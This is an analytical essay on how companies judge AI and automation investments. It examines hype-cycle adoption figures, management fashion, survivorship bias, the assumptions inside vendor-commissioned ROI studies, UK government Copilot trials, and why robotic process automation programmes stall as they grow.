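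Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* places AI agents at the peak of the hype cycle. In its survey of technology executives, 17% of organisations had deployed agents and more than 60% expected to do so within two years, the most aggressive plans for any emerging technology in the survey. Gartner also expects companies to cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value or weak risk controls.

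These figures fit the 2003 description of the curve badly. Linden and Fenn expected almost no adoption at the peak, and 17% is well above that. They expected the plateau to start at around 30%, yet McKinsey's 2025 survey found 88% of organisations using some form of AI in the year that generative AI was supposedly sliding into the trough. The comparison is rough, because McKinsey's figure includes companies that use AI for very little, and Gartner says that most agent deployments are narrow. But companies have clearly adopted generative AI much earlier in the cycle than Linden and Fenn's stages suggest. "In the trough" describes how people feel about the returns, so a company can't infer from it how many others use the technology or how good the models are.

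### A shared story about what the software is for

The hype cycle curve shows enthusiasm rising but doesn't explain how it spreads. The information systems researchers Burton Swanson and Neil Ramiller proposed one explanation in a 1997 paper. They argued that a company considering a new technology has no experience of it and has to get its ideas from others. Vendors, consultants, journalists, academics and early customers jointly develop a story about what the technology is and how companies should use it, which Swanson and Ramiller called an "organizing vision".

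The story told about a new product helps buyers in several ways. For example, a finance director considering an AI agent for invoices can learn what it is from the phrase "a digital worker for the accounts department". Talk of rising costs and faster competitors gives her a reason to want it that she can repeat to the board. As the story spreads, it also attracts people and money. Vendors build connections to common ERP suites, consultants train staff, and job applicants list the skill. By the time she buys, the project may be easier than it would have been two years earlier because so many people believed the story.

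The community settles on its story when hardly anyone has experience to check it against, as happened with the total MIS. Vendors also rename older products to fit a popular story. Wang, an information systems researcher at the University of Maryland, has argued in the Journal of the Association for Information Systems that a concept's popularity in discussions of IT itself increases adoption of the technology behind it. If so, a surge in purchases is partly caused by the talk, so it is not independent evidence that the talk was right.

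Analyst firms serve both sides of the market. Vendors brief them on products, and buyers ask them what to purchase and describe how earlier purchases turned out. The sociologists Neil Pollock and Robin Williams describe firms such as Gartner as "promissory organisations" whose business is producing expectations about technology. Gartner advertises more than 510,000 client interactions and more than 23,000 vendor briefings. Its analysts learn from buyers about disappointments that a vendor would never publicise, which is a good reason to take their judgements seriously. Gartner says it produces its research without outside influence, but even a wholly independent analyst can influence the market by naming a category, as Gartner did with ERP.

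Vendors then use the analysts' work to sell their products. Hyland's *2026 Gartner® Hype Cycle™ for Agentic AI* offers Gartner's report for free and invites readers to find out why 42% of organisations plan to deploy AI agents in the next 12 months. Gartner's announcement gave more prominence to the 17% that had already done so. A plan to deploy agents falls short of a signed contract, let alone a higher profit. The software company eccenca (2025) announced that Gartner had "recognized" it as a sample vendor in a chart for the power industry. A sample vendor is an example of a company that sells the technology, so the listing means much less than the announcement implies.

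### Buying to look modern

A company may also buy a technology because of how the purchase looks. *Management Fashion* (Abrahamson, 1996) defines a management fashion as a passing collective belief that certain techniques are at the forefront of management progress. Consulting firms, management gurus, the business press and business schools help spread such beliefs.

Abrahamson argues that investors, customers and directors find it hard to see how well a company is run, so they judge it by whether it uses up-to-date methods, which they can see. Aksom describes this as a "norm of progress", the expectation that a well-managed company will behave rationally and keep adopting better techniques. A company that stops adopting them may lose support, even if its old methods work well. Managers therefore have a reason to want something new, and consultants and publishers compete to work out what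 managers will want and supply it first. Abrahamson didn't think these suppliers simply impose fashions on gullible managers. He wrote that business schools that fall behind in this competition come to look peripheral, and he wanted scholars to intervene to make the process more useful.

Companies can have good reasons to copy each other. If ten competitors install the same software, that is some evidence that it's useful, because they probably had reasons for choosing it. A company may also need software that works with its customers' systems. Copying is fashion when companies win approval for adopting a technique whether or not it improves their results. Staw and Epstein (2000) found that companies associated with popular management techniques, such as quality programmes and teams, didn't perform better financially but were more admired and paid their chief executives more.

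Wang (2010), in *The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology*, ran a similar test on software. He studied 109 large American companies between 1994 and 2003 and eight technologies that had been fashionable, including ERP, e-commerce and customer relationship management. He counted how often each company's name appeared in articles that also mentioned one of the technologies while that technology was gaining popularity, and he used survey data on how much the company had budgeted for the technologies. He compared both measures with the company's score in Fortune's list of most admired companies, its chief executive's salary and bonus, and its returns on assets, equity and sales.

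| | Reputation a year later | Chief executive's pay a year later | Financial performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's name appears more often beside a fashionable technology | Higher, even if the company hadn't bought it | Higher | No difference |
| Company invests more in fashionable technologies | Higher | Higher, by about $45,000 per $1 million invested | Lower the next year, higher by the third |

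A company thus gained reputation just by appearing in the same articles as a fashionable technology. The gain disappeared once the technology had passed its peak in the press, as Abrahamson's theory would predict but a theory based only on the software's usefulness would not. The pay result matters for adoption claims because it means chief executives have a personal reason to announce a technology early, regardless of how the company then performs.

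The sizes of these effects are less trustworthy than their direction. Wang reports that each $1 million of investment was associated with an extra 0.66 points of reputation on a scale of 1 to 10. If that held across the whole scale, a company could move from the bottom to the top by investing about $14 million, a small sum for a Fortune 500 company. Wang also did not run an experiment. A confident, growing company might invest more in new software and also become more admired for other reasons, although comparing each year's investment with the following year's results makes this somewhat less likely.

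Wang's study is also evidence against dismissing fashionable software. The companies that invested did better by the third year, after an early dip in performance that resembles the slowdown Hitt, Wu and Zhou found after ERP installations. Most of the eight technologies became part of ordinary work after the press had moved on. By contrast, many companies dropped quality circles, small groups of workers who met to solve production problems, once they went out of fashion, and kept few benefits. Software may stay in place after the enthusiasm has gone partly because staff have moved their records into it. But Wang sampled large companies that had made Fortune's list, so the study could be missing some of the companies that failed projects hurt most.

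### Why buyers mostly hear from the winners

Even a manager who ignores fashion and looks for evidence sees examples that aren't typical. Jerker Denrell, a management scholar then at Stanford, explained why in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003). Companies learn from other companies, but they can observe only the survivors, and books and the business press concentrate on the most successful of those. A summary of Denrell's argument by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004) notes that companies with unsuccessful strategies either close or change course, so information about those strategies becomes scarce.

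An invented example shows how strong the effect can be:

1. A hundred companies try a new AI tool.
2. Twenty of them gain from it, through luck or skill, and 80 don't.
3. Fifteen of the 20 describe their project at a conference. Of the 80 others, one does.
4. The audience hears 16 talks, and 15 of them, or 94%, are about successes.

The true success rate in the example is 20%, and nobody has lied about it. The vendor invited its happiest customers, and the managers of failed projects had nothing to gain by travelling to a conference to talk about them.

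The audience couldn't use the talks to tell a good tool from a bad one. If the tool had helped 50 of the 100 companies and people's willingness to speak had stayed the same, about 98% of the talks would have described successes. If it had helped only five, the figure would still have been about 76%. MIT Sloan Management Review suggests that managers watch whether attendance at a technology's conferences is growing. That is a sensible way to measure attention, but managers can learn little from it about results. Commissioned return-on-investment studies have a similar problem when the vendor picks the customers.

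Studying only successful companies can also make reckless choices look wise. Suppose 50 companies let an AI agent pay invoices with no human check. Ten save a lot of money, while the other 40 pay so many wrong bills that they abandon the project. Another 50 companies keep a clerk in charge of approvals, and all save a little. A consultant who studies the ten biggest savers will find that they all removed the human check, and may recommend doing so. The observation is accurate, but it leaves out the 40 companies where removing the check failed.

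In a computer model that David Strang and Michael Macy published in 2001, companies that were unhappy with their results copied what the most successful companies were doing, and dropped it if their own results didn't improve. Practices spread rapidly and then collapsed, even when they had little or no value. This happened partly because even a worthless practice gains apparent success stories as more companies adopt it. If 10 companies in 1,000 use one, chance alone will put about one of them among the 100 top performers. Once 300 use it, about 30 of the top 100 will, and a journalist can find 30 impressive companies to write about. The companies that copy it get no benefit, and after a while they start to drop it.

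A model can only show that this could happen, and real software often has value. Digital's XCON was a success, and an engineer could learn a lot from how its builders did it. The mistake was treating it as typical, since most of the expert systems Gill traced didn't last. A conference talk is good evidence that a tool can work somewhere. To learn how often it works, a buyer has to ask how many customers started at the same time as the speaker and how many of them still use it.

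Once enthusiasm fades, the stories buyers hear can be skewed toward failure. Linden and Fenn note that in the trough the press loses interest except for a few cautionary tales. Readers who see only these will underestimate a technology as badly as the conference audience overestimated it. For example, Hershey's troubled ERP launch is much more famous than its smooth upgrade.

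## How a vendor's return figure is built

A buyer who asks a software vendor for evidence often gets a report with a large ROI percentage on the cover. Vendors pay consulting firms and other researchers to produce many of these reports. Some include every step of the calculation, so a reader can check how much of the return comes from customers' experience and how much from assumptions.

### Blue Prism's 330%

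The RPA vendor SS&C Blue Prism commissioned Forrester's *The Total Economic Impact™ Of SS&C Blue Prism Intelligent Automation Platform* (2024), which estimated a three-year ROI of 330% for the vendor's software. The software combines RPA with business process management (BPM), which moves a whole job, such as an insurance claim, from one step or department to the next.

The consultants interviewed five people at customers that Blue Prism had named. Three of the five ran automation for their employers, so they had a personal interest in its success. The consultants also surveyed 166 managers responsible for RPA or BPM. They combined the answers into a "composite", an invented financial services company with 10,000 employees and $4 billion in revenue, and calculated what the software would be worth to it. The 330% is the composite's return, and Forrester doesn't give a measured ROI for any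 real customer. The composite doesn't match the survey well, since 83% of the respondents worked for organisations with less than $250 million in revenue.

| Item | Three-year value | Main basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit: business growth | $50.3m | Assumptions about the composite, plus one rate from the survey |
| Benefit: productivity | $12.7m | Hours saved according to interviewees, valued at a standard wage |
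| Benefit: staff retention | $4.2m | One rate from the survey, plus an assumed cost of replacing staff |
| Benefit: compliance | $2.4m | Assumptions, since the interviewees had no figures |
| Cost: platform fees | $2.2m | Assumption about the composite |
| Cost: implementation | $1.2m | Mostly consultants' fees reported by interviewees |
| Cost: building, running and maintaining the automations | $8.4m | Assumed team size at a standard salary |
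| Cost: change management | $4.3m | Retraining time reported by interviewees, for an assumed number of staff |

To allow for risk, the consultants cut each benefit by 10% and raised each cost by 5 to 15%. They then discounted later years' amounts by 10% a year to get present values. The benefits total $69.57 million and the costs $16.17 million. The difference, $53.4 million, is 330% of the costs.

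Business growth makes up 72% of the benefits. Without it, the ROI falls to about 19%, and the composite's payback period rises from under six months to a little over two years. If productivity were the only benefit, the composite would lose money, with an ROI of about minus 22%.

Forrester's cost estimates are more realistic than many buyers would expect. Platform fees are only about 14% of the total. The largest cost is the team of specialists who build and maintain the automations, and that team grows from five people to 31.

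The growth estimate for the third year works like this:

1. The composite has 500,000 customers who each spend $8,000 a year. Every year it loses 100,000 of them and recruits as many new ones.
2. The consultants assume that the software increases recruitment by 7%, which adds 7,000 customers.
3. They raise the share of customers who stay by 8%, from 80% to 86.4%, and credit the software with keeping 6,400 people who would have left.
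4. They assume that every customer spends 5% more. The 500,000 existing customers then bring in an extra $200 million, and the 13,400 additional customers bring in about $113 million.
5. They count 10% of this revenue as profit, add $0.6 million for signing up new customers faster, and deduct 10% for risk. The result is $28.7 million.

The 5% increase in spending accounts for nearly two-thirds of the extra revenue. Forrester gives the source of both this figure and the 7% increase in recruitment as "Composite", meaning that they are features of the invented company. The 10% profit margin is a standard figure the consultants use, and only the improvement in customer retention comes from the survey.

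The other evidence for growth is weak. When the consultants asked which strategic objectives automation would help in the next two years, 76% of respondents chose business growth, but this is a hope and doesn't include an amount. Forrester describes growth as the objective respondents considered most important, but they could evidently choose several, since 58% also chose cost savings and 57% customer experience. Fewer than 40% reported that automation had increased average order value. One interviewee's company had grown by 20% a year since buying the software, but nobody can tell how much of that growth the software caused.

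Some choices in the model are conservative. If the share of customers who stay rose from 80% to 86.4%, the composite would keep 32,000 more people, but the consultants counted only 6,400. Growth could also be a real benefit, because a bank that opens accounts in two days instead of 17 may well win customers. Even a tenth of the estimated growth would bring the ROI to about 50%. But a 10% deduction for risk is far too small for an effect that might be close to zero.

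The productivity estimate is more careful. By the third year the automations free nearly 500,000 hours, which the consultants value at $36 each. They count only half of those hours because staff don't put all of their freed time to productive use. One interviewee, whose employer was getting back about 700,000 hours a year, said the same. The 50% rate is a rough estimate that nobody measured at the five customers. About 64% of the freed hours would have to become useful work for productivity alone to cover the costs.

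Forrester discloses that Blue Prism paid for the study, supplied the customers' names and commented on the draft, but took no part in the interviews. Forrester says it kept editorial control and accepted no changes that contradicted its findings. It also tells readers to use their own estimates and makes no claim about the ROI that other companies will get. There is no reason to doubt any of this. But even with editorial control, Forrester relied on five customers chosen by the vendor, who may not be typical, and on an increase in spending that it assumed rather than observed.

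Forrester's 2017 study for Blue Prism concentrated on productivity. By 2024 the consultants considered growth the largest benefit, and an automation manager told them that early buyers had been wrong to look only at savings in staff. The manager may have been right, but a claim about growth is much harder to check than one about clerks' hours.

### Why vendors pay for such studies

Forrester (2022) used the same method to calculate what its studies are worth to the vendors who buy them. Its consultants interviewed eight clients and invented a technology company with $500 million in revenue to represent them. This composite company pays $125,000 for a study with four customer interviews and a one-page summary. Staff time and an allowance for risk bring the cost to $157,000. The benefits over 18 months are $368,000, for an ROI of 134%.

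About half of those benefits are profit from new customers. In the first six months after publication, a marketing campaign based on the study attracts 60% more leads (possible customers who have shown interest), and 2.5% of them buy instead of 1%, so a campaign that would have produced about six sales produces 25. The rest come from saved time, because salespeople no longer build their own financial case for each customer and the marketing department writes one fewer report.

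The clients wanted studies that would help them sell. A marketing executive at a cybersecurity company said its salespeople were getting stuck on price and "needed more ammunition". Others used their studies to revive stalled deals or to give a customer's finance department a reason to approve the purchase. Buyers had been sceptical of the vendors' own case studies, and all eight clients said Forrester's name gave them the credibility they had lacked. One telecommunications company collected 3,785 leads from its study, more than twice as many as from its next most successful report.

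These clients also chose carefully which customers the consultants would meet, and some took up to eight weeks to find them. One advised finding thoughtful customers who "will tell the right story". A customer who had abandoned the software would have had little chance of taking part, which is the selection problem that Denrell described. A vendor that expected a poor result would also have little reason to spend $125,000 on a study.

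Forrester's 134% ROI assumes 625 leads from each campaign, a figure from the interviews, although Forrester describes the composite as a company that gets 200. With 200 leads and everything else unchanged, the ROI is about 57%, so the investment is still profitable. The clients' accounts are reasonable evidence that the studies help to sell software, but that is not evidence that the advertised returns are accurate.

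### Staff who cost nothing at Telefónica O2

The ROI of 650 to 800% at the mobile operator Telefónica O2 has a different weakness, in its costs. The company tested RPA in 2010 on two simple, frequent tasks. One was the SIM swap, in which a customer gets a new SIM card but keeps the old number. The IT department already had a BPM system and doubted that the company needed anything else, so a team also used that system to automate SIM swaps and a similar task. This took three weeks, compared with two for the RPA trial, and both tools worked.

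According to Lacity and colleagues, the company expected RPA to bring a net benefit of nearly £1 million over three years and the BPM system to bring none. They attribute the difference to the IT staff that the BPM system needed. The back office planned to staff the RPA work by moving some of its own people from process improvement to automation, which would have "zero effect" on its budget.

This is a reasonable way to draw up a department's budget, but it leaves out a cost to the company. Telefónica O2 was still paying those employees, who could have been doing other valuable work, such as process improvement. Before automating anything, the company had cut its back-office headcount by 10% by dropping and simplifying tasks. The projections therefore included the cost of developers for one tool but not for the other.

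The RPA team eventually had three developers. If each cost the company £40,000 a year, including tax and overheads, and all three worked on RPA for the full three years, they would add £360,000 to the costs. The effect on the ROI depends on the original costs, which Lacity and colleagues don't report. Those costs can be inferred from the net benefit and the ROI only if both figures cover the same processes, years and costs, and the researchers don't say whether they do. The £1 million was an early projection, while the ROI is for the programme as it stood in 2015. By then Wayne Butterfield, who had led the work, was speaking of savings of "two, three, or four million". The table therefore uses two possible net benefits.

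| Assumed net benefit over three years | Reported ROI | Implied cost | ROI with three developers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 million | 650% | £154,000 | 125% |
| £1 million | 800% | £125,000 | 132% |
| £3 million | 650% | £462,000 | 321% |
| £3 million | 800% | £375,000 | 359% |

RPA pays for itself in every row, and it still beats a rival with no net benefit. But the ROI falls by more than half, and by about four-fifths if the net benefit was £1 million, because the original costs were so small that any omitted expense changes the percentage a lot. The £360,000 is probably a little too high, since the team began with two people and added the third later. But the company also spent about 16 weeks getting its computers to run the robots at an acceptable speed, and the researchers don't say whether the ROI includes that work.

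The benefits at Telefónica O2 are more believable than those of Forrester's composite. An Indian outsourcing company did much of the back-office work and charged largely by the hour. When a robot took over a task, Telefónica O2 could buy fewer hours, so the freed time saved money almost automatically. In 2015 the outsourcer had about 250 people on the remaining back-office work, and Lacity and colleagues estimate that it would have needed nearly 500 without automation. Butterfield also had detailed records, going back years before the robots arrived, of how long each task took. The Telefónica O2 case does not establish whether other companies could repeat the savings at the same scale.

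### Microsoft 365 Copilot in commissioned studies and government trials

The South African news site TimesLIVE (2024) ran a Microsoft-sponsored article with a headline saying that the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot "drove" an ROI of up to 353% for small and medium-sized companies. The past tense was misleading, because the figure was a projection. According to the article's footnote, it came from the highest of three scenarios, and the middle one had an ROI of 243%. For the lowest scenario, the footnote gives a net benefit of $358,000 but no ROI. If the costs were the same in all three, that scenario's ROI was about 132%.

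The projection comes from a study by Forrester (2024), whose consultants interviewed 12 people at seven companies that had used Copilot. They also surveyed 266 decision-makers at companies that were introducing generative AI tools "like" Copilot, so some respondents may not have used the product.

Forrester (2025), also commissioned by Microsoft, estimated a lower ROI of 116% for large companies. The composite company in this study has 25,000 employees and gives 10,000 of them licences by the third year. Its benefits come to $36.8 million and its costs to $17.1 million, with training ($6.9 million) costing more than the licences ($5.7 million). Extra sales account for $14.8 million of the benefits, and time saved by users outside sales, marketing and customer service accounts for $18.8 million. The consultants assume that each of these users saves nine hours a month and uses half of that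 time productively.

Nine hours a month is about 26 minutes per working day. UK government employees reported the same saving in the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), which gave licences to 20,000 people in late 2024. The commissioned study's figure for how much time users feel they save therefore matches one from researchers who had nothing to sell. However, the trial was part of a government effort to spread AI in the public sector, so its organisers weren't entirely neutral either.

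The 26-minute figure is also rough. The survey's 7,115 respondents chose from ranges between "none or less than 5 minutes" and "more than an hour", and the Government Digital Service averaged the midpoints, counting the top range as 60 minutes. It warned that self-reported savings need to be read alongside other research on what they mean in practice. Enthusiastic users were probably more likely to answer. In the survey, 39% said they used Copilot several times a day, but usage records from one participating department show an average of 1.14 Copilot actions per licence holder per working day.

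The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared survey answers from 1,716 users and 2,535 colleagues without licences, adjusting for differences in job, seniority and interest in AI. It estimated that users saved 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. The comparison makes this figure more trustworthy than the 26 minutes, though the data were still self-reported and the department didn't assign licences at random or measure anything before the trial.

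The table below uses these estimates in the model from Forrester's study for Microsoft. It keeps the study's wages and costs but leaves out the sales growth and the benefits for recruitment and staff retention. It assumes 21 working days a month and the same time saving for every user, including sales staff.

| Time saved per working day | ROI if half of it becomes useful work | ROI if a quarter does |
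|---|---|---|
| 26 minutes | 65% | −18% |
| 19 minutes | 22% | −39% |

Copilot's time savings alone can cover its cost, even at the more conservative estimate of 19 minutes. The result depends more on how much of the saved time goes to useful work, which none of these studies measured.

The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) is the source of the figure of 1.14 actions a day and the best evidence on what happened to the saved time. The department gave out 1,000 licences, about 70% to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff, and analysed 300 diaries in which users had recorded their tasks. It found no robust evidence that saved time was leading to higher productivity, and colleagues without licences hadn't noticed any improvement. Some users said they had spent the time on more valuable work, while others had gone to training sessions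 or taken a lunchtime walk. This is limited evidence against Copilot, because measuring productivity wasn't a key aim and the department collected little data on it.

The department was also stricter about what counted as a saving. It counted time as lost if a user threw away Copilot's output or did the task only because Copilot was available. These corrections cut the average saving from 1.5 hours to 1.3 for drafting a document, and from 0.8 hours to nothing for presentations. For generating images, they turned a saving of 1.5 hours into a loss of half an hour. The corrected figures may be too low, because a new task can be worth doing, such as summarising a meeting that nobody would otherwise have minuted.

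Because users may misjudge their own speed, the department also watched six people with Copilot and five without it do set tasks. The groups were far too small for firm conclusions, but the differences between tasks were large. Copilot users summarised reports in under 13 minutes on average, compared with more than 41 minutes without it, and their summaries were more accurate. They were slower and less accurate at data analysis in Excel, although users' diaries had recorded time savings for such work. They finished presentation slides about eight minutes sooner but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 5 for people without Copilot. A buyer who applied one average time saving to every department would overestimate the benefit to some and underestimate it for others.

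These trials all took place in late 2024 and early 2025, and AI models have improved a great deal since then, so the trials' figures for time saved are probably out of date. Better models may free more hours, but a company still has to find out how its employees use those hours.

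## Why software-robot pilots work and large programmes stall

The invented company in Forrester's study for Blue Prism kept adding robots for three years. Few real companies have taken RPA that far. Many ran a successful pilot with one or two robots and then found that later robots took longer to build and saved less, largely because of how robots work.

### How a robot does a clerk's job

Suppose a company wants a robot to enter supplier invoices into its ERP system. A developer writes down every step a clerk takes, and the robot repeats them:

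1. The robot starts at a set time, opens a spreadsheet of new invoices and reads the first row.
2. It opens the ERP system and logs in with its own user name and password.
3. It finds the order-number box, types in the number from the spreadsheet and copies the order's value from the next screen.
4. It applies the developer's rules, such as "if the invoice is within 2% of the order, continue; otherwise put it on a list for a clerk".
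5. It types the amount into the payment screen, presses "Save", waits for the confirmation message and goes on to the next row.

The robot has to recognise the order-number box. Early "screen scrapers" replayed mouse clicks at fixed positions, so they failed if a window moved. Newer tools identify the box as an object in the program, for example by its label.

A pilot can be quick because RPA works "outside-in", as *A Nascent Taxonomy of Machine Learning in Intelligent Robotic Process Automation* (2025) puts it, with the robot acting as another user of the ERP system. According to *Get ready for robots* (2016), by the consulting firm EY, a skilled team can typically automate a simple task in two to four weeks, and most office staff can build a simple robot after a day or two of training. A pilot also has few ways to go wrong, because it involves one process and perhaps two systems, and the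 developer who built the robot is still there to fix it.

### Why upkeep grows

The robot depends on screens that other people control. Reordering the buttons or relabelling the menus in a program can silently break a robot's script, according to *UFO2* (2025). If "Order no." becomes "PO number", a clerk carries on, but a robot may stop or type the number into the wrong box. A new compulsory field, a pop-up message or a change in the tax rules can have the same effect.

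Upkeep therefore grows with the number of robots and the number of systems they use. If 50 robots each use three systems, and each system changes a relevant screen twice a year, there are 300 possible breakages a year, more than one every working day. If checking and repairing each takes half a day, the work takes about two-thirds of a developer's year. Maintaining XCON's rules was a similar burden for Digital in the 1980s.

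Researchers have mostly described this maintenance burden without measuring it. The studies reviewed in *Robotic Process Automation* (2020) disagree about it. One describes RPA as cheap to introduce but costly and tedious to maintain, while others call it flexible and easy to modify. *Towards Discovering Erratic Behavior in Robotic Process Automation with Statistical Process Control* (2023) cites earlier work claiming that organisations with many robots very often spend more time maintaining them than automating anything new.

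*Theorising Robotic Process Automation as Socio-Technical Change* (Doolin, Techatassanasoontorn and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest independent account of a single robot. It follows a university's first RPA project from late 2019 to late 2022. The robot found applications from school leavers in the student records system, checked them against an outside university-entrance system and produced letters with provisional offers. New releases of the records system sometimes removed or changed an item the robot expected, and admissions staff went back to processing applications by hand until the developer fixed it. The team wanted to test the robot earlier against each release, but that required a third robot licence, which the university couldn't afford.

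The robot also slowed down when many people were using the records system, and the admissions manager said one of his staff would sometimes have been quicker. The university had the records software changed to suit the robot, so the promise of leaving existing systems alone didn't fully hold. Staff still liked the robot because it left them with the applications that needed thought. The IT manager considered the pilot a success even though it saved less time than expected, because its main purpose had been to learn about the technology.

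### Falling returns across ten processes

The university started with applications from school leavers because they were the simplest and numbered in the thousands. It then considered two more processes, but found that neither happened often enough to justify the development time. Most companies would also automate their simplest, most frequent work first, so later robots tend to be less worthwhile than the pilot.

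Deloitte's *The robots are waiting* (2018) describes the typical list of candidate processes as a few valuable ones followed by a very large number of minor ones, with an average value of around $50,000 each. Deloitte also estimates that a company needs about 20 developers and 10 analysts to automate 100 processes a year. If each employee costs $100,000 a year, building one robot costs $30,000.

The invented example below uses both figures and treats the $50,000 as a yearly saving, although Deloitte doesn't give a period. Each robot costs $30,000 to build and $10,000 a year to maintain, for a total of $60,000 over three years.

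| Process | Saving per year | Three-year ROI of this process | Three-year ROI of all processes so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $180,000 | 800% | 800% |
| 2 | $100,000 | 400% | 600% |
| 3 | $65,000 | 225% | 475% |
| 4 | $45,000 | 125% | 388% |
| 5 | $33,000 | 65% | 323% |
| 6 | $25,000 | 25% | 273% |
| 7 | $19,000 | −5% | 234% |
| 8 | $14,000 | −30% | 201% |
| 9 | $11,000 | −45% | 173% |
| 10 | $8,000 | −60% | 150% |

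Together, the last four robots lose $84,000, but a manager who looks only at the programme's total return will see a healthy 150%. The company should stop after the sixth robot, even though it would then appear stuck in a survey.

If maintenance costs $20,000 a year per robot, the sixth process loses money too, and the return on all ten falls to 67%. Deloitte's report on its 2017 survey, *The robots are ready. Are you?*, however, mentions a client that expected later robots to cost less because they could reuse components from earlier ones. If reuse halved the cost of building the last four robots in the example, the seventh would pay for itself, but the other three still wouldn't.

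### Estimates that shrink

The example optimistically assumes that later processes are as easy to automate as the first. Developers often discover how irregular a process is only after they have started. McKinsey's *How to avoid the three common execution pitfalls that derail automation programs* describes a global bank with a business case worth millions of dollars. The bank's estimate of how much of the potential value it could capture in the first year fell from 80% to 50%, then to 30%, then to less than 10% once development was under way. It then spent more than a year on a platform combining RPA with AI, with much the same result.

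McKinsey doesn't break down the bank's figures, but it blames poor input data, variations between clients and undocumented procedures. The effects of such problems compound. Suppose a robot can handle only cases that meet several conditions, such as a complete form, a standard contract and an approved supplier, and that 80% of cases meet each condition, independently of the others. The robot can then handle 80% of cases with one condition, 33% with five and 9% with eleven.

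A professional-services firm in the same article had hoped to cut the cost of a team of 20 who processed transactions by hand by 60%. The team turned out to serve hundreds of customers with their own requirements, using more than five input systems. The resulting robot had hundreds of variations and still needed people to step in at several points. The firm abandoned it and had its IT department connect the systems in the conventional way.

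### Ordinary mistakes and time that drifts away

EY's paper concentrates on more mundane problems. In one worked example, a company wants to take a simple data-cleaning robot from pilot to routine use, which should take two to four weeks. It makes three mistakes:

- It uses the documents and approval stages of a conventional software project, so the job takes six to eight weeks.
- Its poorly trained staff overlook matters such as error handling and scheduling, which adds two to three weeks of testing and rework.
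- It insists on automating the awkward last 30% of the process, which adds another two to four weeks.

The total is 10 to 15 weeks. EY calls this a "multiplier effect", although the delays only add up. The example is an illustration from a firm that sells RPA consulting, so it can't show how often such delays occur. Deloitte reported a similar range from its own work, with robots of medium complexity taking 4 to 24 weeks. It blamed slow IT departments and thought the longest projects no longer made economic sense.

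EY also warns that even when a robot works, staff "drift off" to other work unless the company reorganises the team, usually to give customers better service or do something more interesting. The planned savings then never reach the accounts, and senior managers refuse to pay for the next phase.

Robots that automate small processes are especially likely to free time without saving salaries. EY recommends choosing processes that save at least half a full-time job, but that might be two hours a week for each of ten clerks, which wouldn't remove anyone's salary. Ten such robots in one department would free five jobs' worth of time, and the company could save those salaries by leaving vacancies unfilled. If the same robots were spread across ten departments, they would probably save no salaries. Telefónica O2 largely avoided this problem because its outsourcer charged by the hour. The freed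 hours may still benefit customers, but they don't show up as savings in the budget.

### How many companies reached scale

The most quoted evidence that RPA programmes stall is Deloitte's finding that only 3% of organisations had scaled RPA to 50 or more robots. The figure comes from an online survey of 424 respondents in September 2017. In a second survey, in June 2018, the share was 4% of 478 respondents. These shares represent roughly 13 and 19 people, too few to establish a trend. Cox's *Why initial RPA projects fail… & how to succeed* combines the 3% from 2017 with the 478 respondents from 2018.

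The 3% is a share of all respondents, including the 47% who hadn't started using RPA. About 6% of those who had at least tried it had reached 50 robots, as had about 13% of those with more than five. Even the 13% doesn't show how many companies failed to scale, since some had only just begun and others were too small to need 50 robots.

Counting robots is also a poor way to measure success. Deloitte describes a retail bank where around 150 robots did the work of at least 400 people, and a competitor that needed about 500 robots for the same amount of work. Deloitte's measure, the number of robots, makes the second bank look more than three times as advanced, although its robots were worse designed.

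Later surveys found more companies at scale. The share was 8% in 2019, according to ITPro's *Almost three-quarters of businesses now use automation technologies*, and 13% in 2020, according to Deloitte. By then the threshold was 51 automations rather than a number of robots. One robot can run several automations, so this change may explain part of the increase. The share was still 13% in the 2021–22 survey, according to *Companies turn to automation to enable remote working*.

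In 2018, 95% of the 81 respondents who had implemented RPA said that it met or exceeded their expectations for productivity. But Deloitte's *Automation with intelligence*, which reports on a 2021–22 survey of 479 executives, found that over half hadn't calculated how much their automation programme had cut costs. The average payback period for companies running pilots had lengthened from 16 to 22 months. Deloitte attributes this to larger and more ambitious investments. Falling returns on later processes would also lengthen payback, and the survey data can't distinguish between these explanations.

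### Programmes that grew

Some programmes did become large. A global manufacturer automated 30 finance processes in three rounds, and more than 50 robots took on 30% of the staff's work in collecting payments. Deloitte reports that operating costs fell by more than 30%. The manufacturer had first simplified and standardised its processes across the Americas, Europe and Asia, so each robot could serve several regions. Standardising addressed the barrier that respondents to Deloitte's surveys named most often, "process fragmentation", which means that offices do nominally the same work in different ways.

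A North American bank described in McKinsey's article redesigned its financial reporting from scratch before automating it. The bank removed an approval stage and unnecessary handovers between five teams, automated 70% of the steps, and cut the time from 12–15 days to 6–8 days. Some of that improvement must have come from the redesign alone, as it did when Ford reorganised its accounts payable department.

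These cases come from consultants describing clients, and consultants have an incentive to pick the best ones. The cases still fit the arithmetic of savings and repairs, because standardising a process turns several small jobs into one large job. Each robot then saves more, and a changed screen needs one repair instead of several.

### What AI agents change

An AI agent that reads screens doesn't need a stored description of each box. The model receives an image or a text version of the page, identifies the box for the order number, and chooses its next action. A developer gives it instructions in ordinary language. This should prevent many of the failures caused by renamed buttons and moved fields, and it makes a new process cheaper to set up.

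AI agents don't make scripted robots obsolete. In *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026) had a scripted robot and an AI agent each download breast-scan reports for 69 patients from the same laboratory website, then repeated the test a week later.

| | Scripted robot | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time per patient | 16 seconds | 207 seconds |
| Cost per report | $0.030 | $0.187 |
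| Correct decisions about which documents to download | 98.9% | 96.5% |

The agent missed five of the 71 reports in the first round and none in the second. The robot missed none in either round, but a programming error sometimes made it download the wrong document. The agent used a small model from 2025, so stronger models would probably make fewer mistakes. More importantly, the website's layout didn't change during the test, so the test didn't measure the agent's main advantage.

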